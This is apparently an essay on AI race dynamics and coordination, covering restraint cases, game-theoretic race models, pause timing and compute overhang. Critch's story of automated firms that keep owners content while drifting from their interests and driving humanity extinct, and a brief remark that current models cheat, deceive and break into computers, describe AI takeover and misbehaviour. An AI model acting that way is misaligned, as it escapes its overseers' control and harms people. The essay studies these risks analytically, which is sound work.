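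Barnett and colleagues predict that AI systems that replace workers will outcompete tools that help them. A person with a vacuum cleaner has to be in the room, whereas a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. Any country that refused such systems would soon fall far behind. This is Dafoe's mechanism with an unusually large advantage for the adopter.

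They also think full automation is desirable, and they end by inviting software engineers to join the company. Their commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but critics have noticed it. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago rejects total determinism and argues that people can still speed up some technologies relative to others. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects that the argument ignores the possibility of humanity getting better at acting together. That may happen over a century, but it would have to happen much faster to affect AI.

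### Whether restraint has held against strong incentives

People do sometimes hold back useful technologies. Barnett and colleagues argue that restraint is easy when there are good substitutes. A country without nuclear power can burn coal or gas, but nuclear weapons have no equivalent, and several countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. Barnett and colleagues accept human cloning as an apparent counterexample, but reply that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone much of an advantage, so one generation of abstention is weak evidence against their view.

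Their claim is therefore narrower than the image of the stream suggests. They expect that efforts to prevent a technology will fail when the technology offers quick and overwhelming advantages. This claim can be hard to test, because a determinist can always say afterwards that the incentive must have been weak wherever restraint worked. To avoid arguing in a circle, one has to estimate the incentive separately from the outcome.

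The research group AI Impacts has tried to do this in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates for the three cases its researcher Jeffrey Heninger has investigated.

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Main obstacle |
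|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering to cool the planet | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements |
| Challenge trials, which infect volunteers to test vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1,000,000 lives for COVID-19 | Ethics boards had more to fear from harm than to gain from success |

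These sums are very large, but a technology can be worth trillions to the world and much less to the person deciding whether to use it. Earlier challenge trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, according to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* It is unclear how much of the benefit the drug companies could have kept. The ethics boards would have taken the blame if a volunteer had died and received little credit if the trial had saved thousands. Restraint held in this case even though the public had a lot to gain from the trials, but the people making the decisions probably had little to gain themselves.

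Geoengineering looks more tempting because AI Impacts puts its cost at $1–10 billion a year. A large country that received a tenth of the estimated benefit would gain at least $100 billion. But most of that benefit would come in the future, and the method works within months or years, so a country can wait without losing much. The restraint on research was also fragile. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on the subject, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years.

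With nuclear power, the incentive was moderate and the restraint was local. Italy banned it while France built many plants, and Italy did not collapse as a result. Restraint also made the technology less attractive later. Until about 1970, each doubling of total capacity cut the cost of building plants by a constant fraction. Regulation and public opposition then led to fewer plants, fewer small experiments and less learning, and American safety rules raised construction costs about tenfold. AI Impacts concludes that limiting the use of a technology can slow its development for a long time. This counts against the strong form of determinism, because earlier decisions weakened the later incentive to build.

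*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives a longer and less systematic list, and argues that economic pressure is weaker than people suppose. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. The delay shows that a very valuable invention can sit unused for a decade, though it isn't a case of restraint, because nobody was holding penicillin back on purpose.

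In *Paths Untaken* (2022), AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas defines restraint more strictly, as an indefinite decision not to develop a technology, or at least not to deploy it. He finds that people delayed, abandoned or left unbuilt a surprising number of strategically promising technologies, though many observers at the time thought them inevitable. He had collected about 160 candidate cases but cautioned that many needed much more analysis.

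People also drop technologies because they don't work well enough. Early electric cars lost to petrol cars, and poor batteries may explain this better than any social choice. AI Impacts marks airships, fracking and several other entries on its list as cases it hasn't investigated.

The cases that AI Impacts did investigate fit the narrower claim fairly well. None offered one company or country a quick and overwhelming advantage over its rivals. AI may well offer one, and AI Impacts expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than the value of nuclear power or geoengineering. Nuclear weapons and genetic engineering are harder tests of the claim.

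Barnett and colleagues also cite controls that failed. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The US government tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within five years. In both cases, one country was trying to keep others from using designs they could copy, so the failures are better evidence against acting alone than against a coordinated decision.

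### Competition does not reward a technology that destroys its owner

The technologies on these lists mostly threatened people other than their developers. A misaligned AI system that took control would also harm the company that built it, so the company could hold back out of self-interest alone. Grace explores this with a simple game in which two players can each build AI or hold back.

A player who builds loses 1 unit. If only one player builds and the world survives, the builder takes 10 units from the other. If either player builds, there is a probability *p* of a disaster in which both players lose 10 units. Grace works through the cases where *p* is 0, 50% and 100%, and her payoffs can be extended to any other value. The table shows the average result for the player who chooses the row.

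| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 9 − 20p | −1 − 10p |
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |

When *p* is below 45%, building is better whatever the rival does, and the game is an ordinary arms race. When *p* is above 90%, holding back is better whatever the rival does. Between 45% and 90%, each player does best by copying the other, so a promise to hold back is worth keeping as long as the rival keeps it too.

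Grace reports that the median machine-learning researcher in a survey put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5–10%. With the payoffs above, a player who believed this would race. But those payoffs are invented, and Grace points out that the loss from human extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building AI. If the loss from disaster is 200 units instead of 10, then once *p* exceeds about 4%, the best reply to a rival who holds back is to hold back too.

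A developer who thinks the risk is 1% will still build, and its rivals then have reason to build too unless they think disaster is almost certain. The determinist can therefore still argue that technology takes its course, because somebody is usually optimistic. Whether that optimist can build the system alone depends on how many others control the chips, money and staff it needs.

### Arrival leaves the date, the owner and the safeguards open

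Barnett and colleagues accept that delaying or regulating a technology may be possible even when giving it up is not. A delay of a few years makes little difference to where the economy ends up, which is what matters to someone who wants to automate it, but it could matter a great deal for alignment research, at least if alignment is moderately hard.

It also matters who gets a technology first. The Aztecs may have been on a similar path to the Spanish and might have developed steel eventually, but in 1519 only the Spanish had steel swords, guns and ocean-going ships. These helped the Spanish conquer the Aztecs, though Cortés also had many local allies and smallpox killed a large part of the population.

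Safeguards can differ just as much. France and the United States built reactors using the same physics but different safety rules, and their costs were very different. Someone could believe that highly capable AI is certain to arrive and still care whether governments require tests before a developer releases it.

However, partial success may be less useful with AI than with reactors. AI Impacts notes that the risks of most past technologies grew with the number of units built, so two nuclear plants were roughly twice as worrying as one. If a single AI system could endanger everyone, a rule that stopped all but one developer would still leave much of the danger.

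## The view that choices and coordination decide the outcome

Even if highly capable AI is certain to arrive, people may still be able to decide whether it arrives safely. People who think so disagree about whose decisions matter most. Dario Amodei thinks careful companies can greatly lower the risk, even before governments act. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks companies and countries also have to bargain with one another, because competition between them could be fatal even if every AI system served its owner. Allan Dafoe, whose theory of competition between societies supports part of the determinists' case, emphasizes the institutions around the technology.

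### What a careful company can do

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks the risk from AI depends heavily on the people who build it and the societies that govern it. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice, with "some fixed, random probability of disaster". Whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and tests. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trained it, how well anyone can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. He says the right choices can make these risks very small, though never zero.

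A company can make most of these choices alone. Amodei expects others to copy them through what he calls a Race to the Top, which relies on imitation and does not yet involve a coordinated decision. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

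Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback. A company influences its rivals more when it is in the lead, but a leading company also speeds up the whole field. He now wants governments to help control the pace.

The claim that risk depends on choices gives little indication of how much they matter. In the earlier table of invented risks, coordination lowered the risk a great deal when alignment was hard and only a little when it was easy. Even MIRI could accept the claim and add that the right choice is not to build. Amodei makes the stronger claim that good choices can make the risks very small while development continues. For that to be true, alignment must also be achievable in the time available.

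### Obedient AI systems with competing owners

Critch's worry would remain even if each developer could align its own systems reasonably well. In a story he published in 2021, companies adopt AI assistants that gradually take over their managers' jobs. The most automated companies negotiate and build faster, so they take business from the rest. Firms in construction, materials, electricity and manufacturing trade more and more with one another, until they need nothing from anyone else. Their boards can't tell whether the companies are still serving people or merely keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies slowly use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, and humanity dies out.

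Nobody in the story chooses this result. Critch varies the details, such as whether companies automate management or engineering first, but every version ends the same way because competition rewards whoever takes the next step. He compares the process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If you want to stop one of them from going, changing the whole group's mind may be easier than holding that person back. Similarly, aligning or shutting down one AI system might do little to stop the process.

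Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that the companies in the story are badly misaligned with their owners, since the shareholders end up with nothing even though the AI systems supposedly work for them. An aligned chief executive would tell the board where things were heading, and the owners could then look for a bargain to avoid it. Carl Shulman, another researcher, made the same point about governments. Honest AI advisers would warn the leaders of the United States and China that they were about to die, and those few governments are powerful enough to force a slowdown.

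Critch answered that by then the boards would have told their systems to stop consulting them. Board meetings slow a company down, so each board gives up more of them to keep pace, while wishing the other boards would stop doing the same. The automated executive warns its board about this and then does as it is told. Critch, who treats alignment as a matter of degree, considers such a system highly but imperfectly aligned, and warns that very small imperfections can add up. Christiano considers it misaligned, because he thinks alignment research is meant to prevent exactly this kind of system, one that keeps its owner happy while drifting away from what the owner really wants.

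This dispute is partly about what a word means, but it also depends on the factual question of how much a company loses by keeping its AI systems answerable to people.

Christiano thinks an owner who spends some income on things people value, instead of reinvesting it, loses very little ground to competitors. Suppose most owners reinvest 99% of their income and one reinvests only 95%. He estimated that this owner's share of the economy would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, the share falls by only about a third. Competition still favors those who reinvest most, as the determinists argue, but their advantage is so small that the effect is very slow. Critch thinks the advantage could be much larger early on, when several rivals are automating at once. Oversight that takes one day a year will hardly affect a company's ability to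 compete, but a company whose speed is halved by oversight may not survive.

Shulman's argument also assumes that governments would get competent advice. A government that has seen AI do well in many fields might trust its judgment too much about how a rival will respond to a military threat. Two honest but overconfident systems could then lead their governments into a war that neither government wanted.

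Critch agreed with his critics that his story would stop being plausible if people fixed either the failure of alignment or the failure of coordination, which fits the model in which one success is enough. But he thought technology companies already had strong reasons to make AI systems do what the companies want, so an extra researcher would do more good by working on bargaining. Christiano thought alignment research was still the easier way to help, because it reduces what a company gives up by being careful.

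Critch estimated at least a 10% chance of extinction this century through a race to the bottom between two or more cultures, and about a 3% chance of a takeover by one dominant power or system. These are one person's guesses, but they show how far he had moved from the usual focus on a single system. Critch and Russell (2023) later argued in *TASRA* that most research on extinction risk had concentrated on a single misaligned system, although such a system is not the only possible cause.

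### Harm with nobody to blame

When a technology does harm, people usually look for somebody who misused it or a designer who made a mistake. In either case, somebody could have prevented the harm shortly before it happened. Dafoe adds a third source of harm, *structural risk*, which comes from how a technology changes the incentives and relationships of the people around it. The combustion engine contributed to urban sprawl, strategic bombing and climate change, but these are hard to trace to one person's malice or negligence.

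AI could create similar problems while working as its designers intended. Suppose a country uses AI to analyse signals from undersea sensors and learns to track its rival's nuclear submarines. The rival can no longer be sure it could retaliate after an attack, so both countries have more reason to strike first in a crisis. Better alignment wouldn't help, because the system is already doing what its owner wants.

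Dafoe thinks intense competition can erode anything people value that slows competitors down, including safety. A critic objected that competition often makes products safer, since parents pay more for safe car seats, and that the real problem is harm to people who aren't customers. Dafoe replied that he meant the part of safety that doesn't help anyone win. Competitors sacrifice more of it when a little extra effort does more to improve their chance of winning. Extra effort makes almost no difference in a lottery or when one side is far ahead, but it can make a large difference when two sides are level.

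### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this idea. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and *μ*, and then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

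A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins with a safe AI, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, while at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The higher *μ* is, the more skill matters compared with taking risks. A team can always gain one point by giving up safety altogether. If *μ* is 0.1, the least capable team can beat the most capable one by being a little more reckless, while if *μ* is 10, recklessness rarely changes the winner.

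The company in the opening example had a three-month lead and wanted four months to test its model. Suppose each month of testing adds 25 percentage points to the chance that the model is safe. Full safety then costs four months, so a three-month lead is worth 0.75 on the model's scale. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can overtake it only by choosing a level below *s* − 0.75. The rival would then receive slightly less than *s* − 0.75, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it let the leader win. It has no reason to overtake as long as

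(1 − e)s ≥ s − 0.75, which means s ≤ 0.75 / e

At full enmity, the leader can test for only three months and has to accept a 25% chance of disaster. If *e* is 0.75 or less, the rival minds losing less and would rather lose than win with so unsafe a system. The leader can then finish all four months of tests, even though the firms haven't agreed to anything.

Here both firms know the size of the lead. Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know even that. In each case the researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

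The case without any information is the easiest to follow. Suppose *n* teams all choose safety *s*, and one of them reduces its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *es* more to it than losing, so it gains *εes*/*μ*. But it would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in those cases it has made its own AI more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

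s = μ / (en)

The chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*, where *μ* is the importance of skill, *e* is the enmity and *n* is the number of teams. The technology largely determines *μ*, while *e* and *n* depend more on people. Doubling *μ* has the same effect as halving *e* or *n*.

The formulas for the other two cases are longer. For two teams they give these chances of disaster:

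| Skill (μ) and enmity (e) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 2, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

When all teams know each other's capabilities, the risk again depends only on *μ* divided by the enmity *e*. When teams know only their own capability, the technology matters more than enmity. Halving *e* then lowers the risk from 67% to 56%, while doubling *μ* lowers it to 33%.

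Armstrong and colleagues think people can do little about *μ*, apart from favouring research approaches in which recklessness gains little. But people can reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects, so the technology isn't necessarily the better thing to work on.

An agreement could achieve more than friendlier feelings. In the top row of the table, when each team knows only its own capability, the winner's average safety is one third. Each team wins half the time and gets nothing from its rival's success, so it can expect a payoff of 1/6. If both teams could promise full safety and trust each other to keep it, each could expect 1/2. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study a different promise, in which companies commit in advance to sharing enormous profits from AI. This would reduce *e* because losing would be less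 bad.

Adding teams usually raises the risk. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, going from two teams to five raises it from 50% to 80% when teams know nobody's capability, and from 67% to 83% when they know everyone's. The effect can reverse when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. If *μ* is 5 and *e* is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

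Surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has reason to cut its testing short. This is a problem for proposals to have inspectors report on each laboratory's progress.

### Luck, openness and the cost of safety

This warning about information depends partly on an assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped it. In their model, two states divide their effort between safety and performance, and luck also affects the result. If their performance levels are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

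exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

The number *m* measures how *decisive* the race is. A state that is 0.75 ahead wins 68% of the time if *m* is 1, and more than 99.9% of the time if *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the better performer becomes certain to win, as in the earlier model.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety raises the chance of winning by more. If two states can see each other's capabilities, they may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or learn that they are nearly level and cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that making everyone's capabilities public is safer than keeping them private, unless the race is highly decisive.

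A technical fact can affect whether a particular kind of coordination is wise. A race tends to be decisive when the new technology improves on an existing one, and less so when somebody still has to find a new idea. Publishing exact comparisons between rivals could therefore be risky if building stronger AI mostly means using known methods with more computing power, but openness looks safer if it needs a breakthrough.

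The size of the gap can matter in other ways too. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a country that is behind leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up, provided the rivalry is only moderate or the country isn't very capable. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain in which the country that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both countries can have reason to keep this bargain even if no one enforces it, but when being first is very valuable, it works only if the gap is neither too wide nor too narrow.

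*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to what their opponent had just done. Because they were playing a game, the result is weak evidence about governments, but it suggests that a widening gap won't always make a race safer.

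All these models need some assumption about what safety costs. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) lets the cost rise as systems improve:

s = A Xᵅ p^(−θ)

Here *X* is the computing power a developer uses for safety, *p* is performance, *A* and *α* describe how productive safety work is, and *θ* measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Suppose *α* and *θ* are both 0.5. If performance quadruples, the same computing power produces half as much safety, and the developer needs four times as much computing power to restore the original level. With every new model, rivals then become more tempted to race, even if they are no more hostile to each other.

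Some methods improve both safety and performance, and developers won't need an agreement to adopt them. For example, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that models perform better when they write out their reasoning, which also makes them easier to oversee.

### How much of the hurry comes from competition

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how much laboratories would slow down under a common rule. The model covers the period between AI that can automate programming and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three laboratories decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. When they race, they finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets the pace for their joint benefit, they take 69 months, and the chance falls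 to about 4%.

Gan distinguishes two reasons why laboratories hurry. Each wants the commercial prize for finishing early, and each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. Removing the competition for the prize first eliminates more than 90% of the difference in risk between racing and coordinating. Removing it second eliminates a smaller share, and the average over the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two causes interact, which is Lewontin's problem of interacting causes.

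The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan treats them as illustrations, so the size of the benefit should not be read as a forecast. His model also assumes that a year of ordinary safety research cuts the danger of every later system by almost two thirds. If the research produced nothing useful, slowing down would only leave people exposed to dangerous systems for longer. The value of coordination in this model therefore depends on a technical assumption about what researchers can do with the extra time.

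In the model, if one laboratory adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than under a common rule. Spending more on safety without slowing down doesn't help enough either. Requiring every laboratory to give a quarter of its computing power to safety lowers the risk from 75% to about 54%. These results suggest that setting a good example will work better for practices that cost a company little than for slowing down. The model isn't quite a test of Amodei's Race to the Top, though, because Gan's laboratories can't attract employees or customers by being careful.

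### When companies can trust one another enough

Companies do sometimes cooperate. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then all at OpenAI, asked what makes cooperation more likely. In most industries, customers, courts and regulators punish companies for dangerous products. These pressures are probably weaker for AI, because customers can't easily judge how safe a complicated system is and because the harm may fall on other people, just as a car with faulty brakes endangers pedestrians as well as the driver.

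"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" identifies five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate: they trust one another, gain a lot if everyone is careful, lose little if they are careful while others are not, gain little by being reckless while others are careful, and lose a lot if everyone is reckless.

A small example shows how the conditions fit together. Suppose a company receives 10 if both it and its rival are careful, and 8 if it rushes while the rival is careful. It receives −6 if it is careful while the rival rushes, and 0 if both rush. If *p* is the probability that the rival will be careful, being careful is the better choice when

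10p − 6(1 − p) > 8p + 0(1 − p)

This requires *p* to be above 75%. If insurance or a government guarantee reduced the loss from being careful alone from 6 to 2, trust of just over 50% would be enough. If the firms instead learned that each would lose 5 if both rushed, the threshold would fall to about 33%. But if rushing past a careful rival were worth 12, no amount of trust would be enough, and only an outside penalty could keep the company careful.

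Technical facts affect most of these numbers. Evidence that AI is dangerous raises the expected harm from mutual recklessness, while the reward for cheating grows if winning the race brings a decisive advantage. Cheaper safety methods reduce what a firm loses by being careful alone, and good verification gives each firm more reason to trust the other.

Askell and colleagues suggest that companies correct false beliefs about one another, work together on shared research problems, and open more of their work to oversight. They also want stronger rewards for meeting safety standards. They concede that the problem may be smaller than it looks, because being first is not always an advantage. A later company can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and can wait until the regulations are clear. The competition may also have no end point, so that companies would try to stay ahead for as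 long as the market lasted. They could still be tempted to rush, particularly if they were at similar stages of development.

### Is good practice enough?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, complains that Amodei mostly asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job properly. Mowshowitz agrees that careless developers can make the risks much worse, and that safeguards deal with most of the problems of today's systems. But he sees no argument that the same will be true of far more capable ones. He also thinks Anthropic needs this belief to justify competing at the front of the field.

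Researchers have found ways to fix many known faults with few resources, as Leike and Chen et al. reported. This is the best evidence for Amodei's view that builders' choices affect the risk. For the reasons Hubinger gives, it doesn't show that good choices can make the risk from a superintelligence very small. Amodei says Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe that it couldn't do so safely, but Mowshowitz doubts that the company would find this out and then act on it.

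Mowshowitz separately objects to the Race to the Top because a company that builds ever more capable systems to influence its rivals also pushes them to build faster. If the best practice they copy is, in his words, "woefully inadequate", it does not make up for the added speed. Amodei replies that Anthropic has sometimes given up revenue and much of its commercial lead for its mission. He also accepts that a company can influence others without leading, though less strongly. That concession weakens the case for staying in front, more so if a company in second place would lose little influence. Amodei cites his experience of recruitment as evidence that the influence is strong, but others cannot easily check it.

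### An agreement could protect the companies that sign it

Companies that agree to slow down also agree to compete less, which in most industries would look like a cartel. Critch names antitrust law as one reason his fictional boards fail to reach a bargain. Today's leading firms could also write safety rules that newcomers can't afford. A $50 million testing programme is a minor expense for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but it could bankrupt a start-up that has raised $100 million.

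The race models make this worry harder to dismiss, because they often show less risk with fewer competitors. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, and Gan finds that total risk rises as laboratories are added in the cases he calculates. Yet a world with one or two AI companies would be at greater risk of a small group using an obedient system to rule everyone else, a danger these models leave out.

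Gan's common rule also serves the laboratories' joint interests. It leaves out the benefits customers lose when progress slows and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone outside the industry. Left to themselves, the laboratories could agree on a pace too slow for customers or too fast for the public. This is a good reason for governments to set the terms, although large companies lobby governments too.

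Regulators could exempt small developers by applying the rules only above a certain amount of computing power. That would protect most start-ups but still burden any that grew large enough to challenge the leaders.

Gan describes another possibility that wouldn't protect the leaders. If every laboratory immediately published its discoveries about capabilities, none could get ahead, so rushing would bring no reward. Each would also bear the full danger its research created, because every discovery would advance its own systems along with everyone else's. In the model, this slows the laboratories to the same pace as a common rule would. In practice, companies publish late and keep some of their work secret, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals, who may not publish in return.

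## Why the moment of a decision changes its effect

Companies and governments that agree to slow AI down still have to choose when to do it. A six-month pause could be nearly useless in one year and very valuable in another, and a few years later nobody may be able to arrange it.

David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they can't tell what needs changing. By the time its harms are plain, businesses, laws and habits depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the early 1900s thought the worst thing about cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads, so it could hardly have written sensible rules about smog or suburbs.

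Collingridge expected forecasts to fail, so he advised decision-makers to choose options they could easily correct later.

Anthropic faced this dilemma in 2023 and 2024, according to Amodei. It expected AI might help people make biological weapons, but could not say what form the danger would take or how to test for it. Laws passed then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. The company therefore supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents, hoping the evidence would later allow more precise rules. This is close to Collingridge's advice, since a legislature can amend a disclosure law fairly easily. By 2026 Amodei thought the risks were clear enough to justify mandatory testing.

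### How early choices become hard to reverse

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist Brian Arthur explained one reason change gets harder. In his model, people choose one at a time between two technologies, A and B. Some prefer A and others prefer B, but each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it.

Suppose each person values the technology they prefer at 10 and the other at 5, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 2 to its value for everyone. People arrive in random order.

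| Round | Newcomer prefers | Value of A | Value of B | Choice | Adopters of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 5 | A | 1 and 0 |
| 2 | B | 7 | 10 | B | 1 and 1 |
| 3 | A | 12 | 7 | A | 2 and 1 |
| 4 | A | 14 | 7 | A | 3 and 1 |
| 5 | A | 16 | 7 | A | 4 and 1 |
| 6 | B | 13 | 12 | A | 5 and 1 |

In round 6, somebody who prefers B chooses A anyway, and everyone who comes later also chooses A. A has won because three people who liked it happened to arrive in a row. This is *path dependence*, in which the result depends on the order of earlier events, including small ones.

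If both kinds of newcomer are equally common, each technology starts with a 50% chance of winning. One extra adopter at the start raises A's chance to 67%, and two raise it to 83%, but an extra adopter after round 6 makes no difference. The outcome also becomes more expensive to reverse. In round 6, a government could keep B in contention by paying the newcomer slightly more than 1, but by round 26 it would have to pay more than 41.

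Economists disagree about how often this leaves people with a worse technology. The QWERTY keyboard is the usual example, but Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that there was little good evidence that any rival layout was better.

AI has increasing returns too. Better systems bring in revenue, which pays for the chips and data used to make the next systems better. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes this loop in one of its models. Because of the loop, an industry with large revenues and many customers is probably harder to slow than it was a few years earlier.

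Political scientists call the open period a *critical juncture*. Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen (2007) define it as a relatively short time in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome. In the example above, the open period lasts for nine adopters on average. A critical juncture can end without change if the people who could have acted do nothing.

### What developers would do with the time

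A pause has little value if it comes when nobody can use it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause made little sense to him for this reason. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception or cheating. He compares studying their alignment problems to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

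Current models cheat, deceive and break into computers, so researchers have real failures to study. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers spend it on alignment.

He is right that researchers can do much more with current models. The automated researchers that Chen and colleagues tested needed actual faults to correct. But Hubinger thinks the hardest alignment problems have mostly not appeared yet. If so, someone in 2028 might make the same argument, with the models of 2026 as the bacteria.

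Many people who wanted an earlier pause also wanted to use the time to set up rules and ways to enforce them. The 2023 letter asked developers to write shared safety protocols and work with governments on regulation. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an off switch before agreeing on a halt. Officials don't need a capable model to set up a register of chips or train inspectors, and this work may take years.

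If a slowdown has to begin by the end of 2029 to do any good, and an agreement takes three years to prepare, negotiators have to start by the end of 2026, before anyone can be sure that the slowdown is necessary.

Amodei's other essay supports this concern. He writes that Congress can take several years to act and worries that recent policy is already at least a year behind. He also signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' request for tools to slow AI. Governments could have begun work on those tools in 2023 without pausing anything. So he may be right that a pause was premature then, and the people who wanted early preparation were also right.

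### Computing power that builds up during a pause

Opponents of a pause also argued in 2023 that it could make later progress more abrupt, as AI researcher Nora Belrose did in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. If a pause stops companies from training larger models but chips and methods keep improving, companies accumulate unused computing power, called a *computing overhang*. When the pause ends, they can use it all at once.

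Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and that better algorithms each year cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third. If both trends continued through a one-year pause, a typical developer could then train a model with about ten times as much effective computing power as before. Without the pause, it might have released several intermediate models during that year.

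The pause would not make the powerful model arrive sooner, since AI would at most catch up with where it would have been without the pause. But people would lose the intermediate models and the warning signs they might have seen in them. That loss matters most to researchers who expect alignment failures to grow gradually and count on noticing the small ones first.

The tenfold figure is probably too high for a pause that companies expect to last. Companies buy chips to earn money from better models, and they would buy fewer if they couldn't train any. Governments could also raise the limit in steps instead of lifting it all at once.

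Restricting chips as well would shrink the hardware overhang, but unused algorithms could still build up. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power for training. Suppose both begin at 10, so that capability is 100. If *A* rises to 100 while a treaty holds *T* at 10, capability stays at 100. If the treaty then collapses and *T* reaches 100 too, capability jumps to 10,000. Real algorithms are unlikely to behave so neatly, but many recent ones do seem to help most in very large training runs.

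### When further waiting costs more than it saves

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) uses mathematics to analyze when to launch a superintelligence. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. A better surgeon may turn up later, but the patient could die first.

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. Without superintelligence, he assumes, they have 40 years left on average. If it goes well, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Suppose the only choice is to launch now or never, and let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching lengthens the average life if

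(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below 97%, but that limit depends heavily on those 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Once waiting is possible, the answer changes. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one. Suppose safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, *P*, at a constant proportional rate *k*. Bostrom's assumptions then imply that people should stop waiting when

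kP = m₀(1 − P) − m₁

The left side is the risk that another year of research would remove. The right side is the chance that somebody dies while waiting for a launch that would have gone well, less a small credit for the year lived in the meantime. If the risk is 50% at the start, the formula gives these results:

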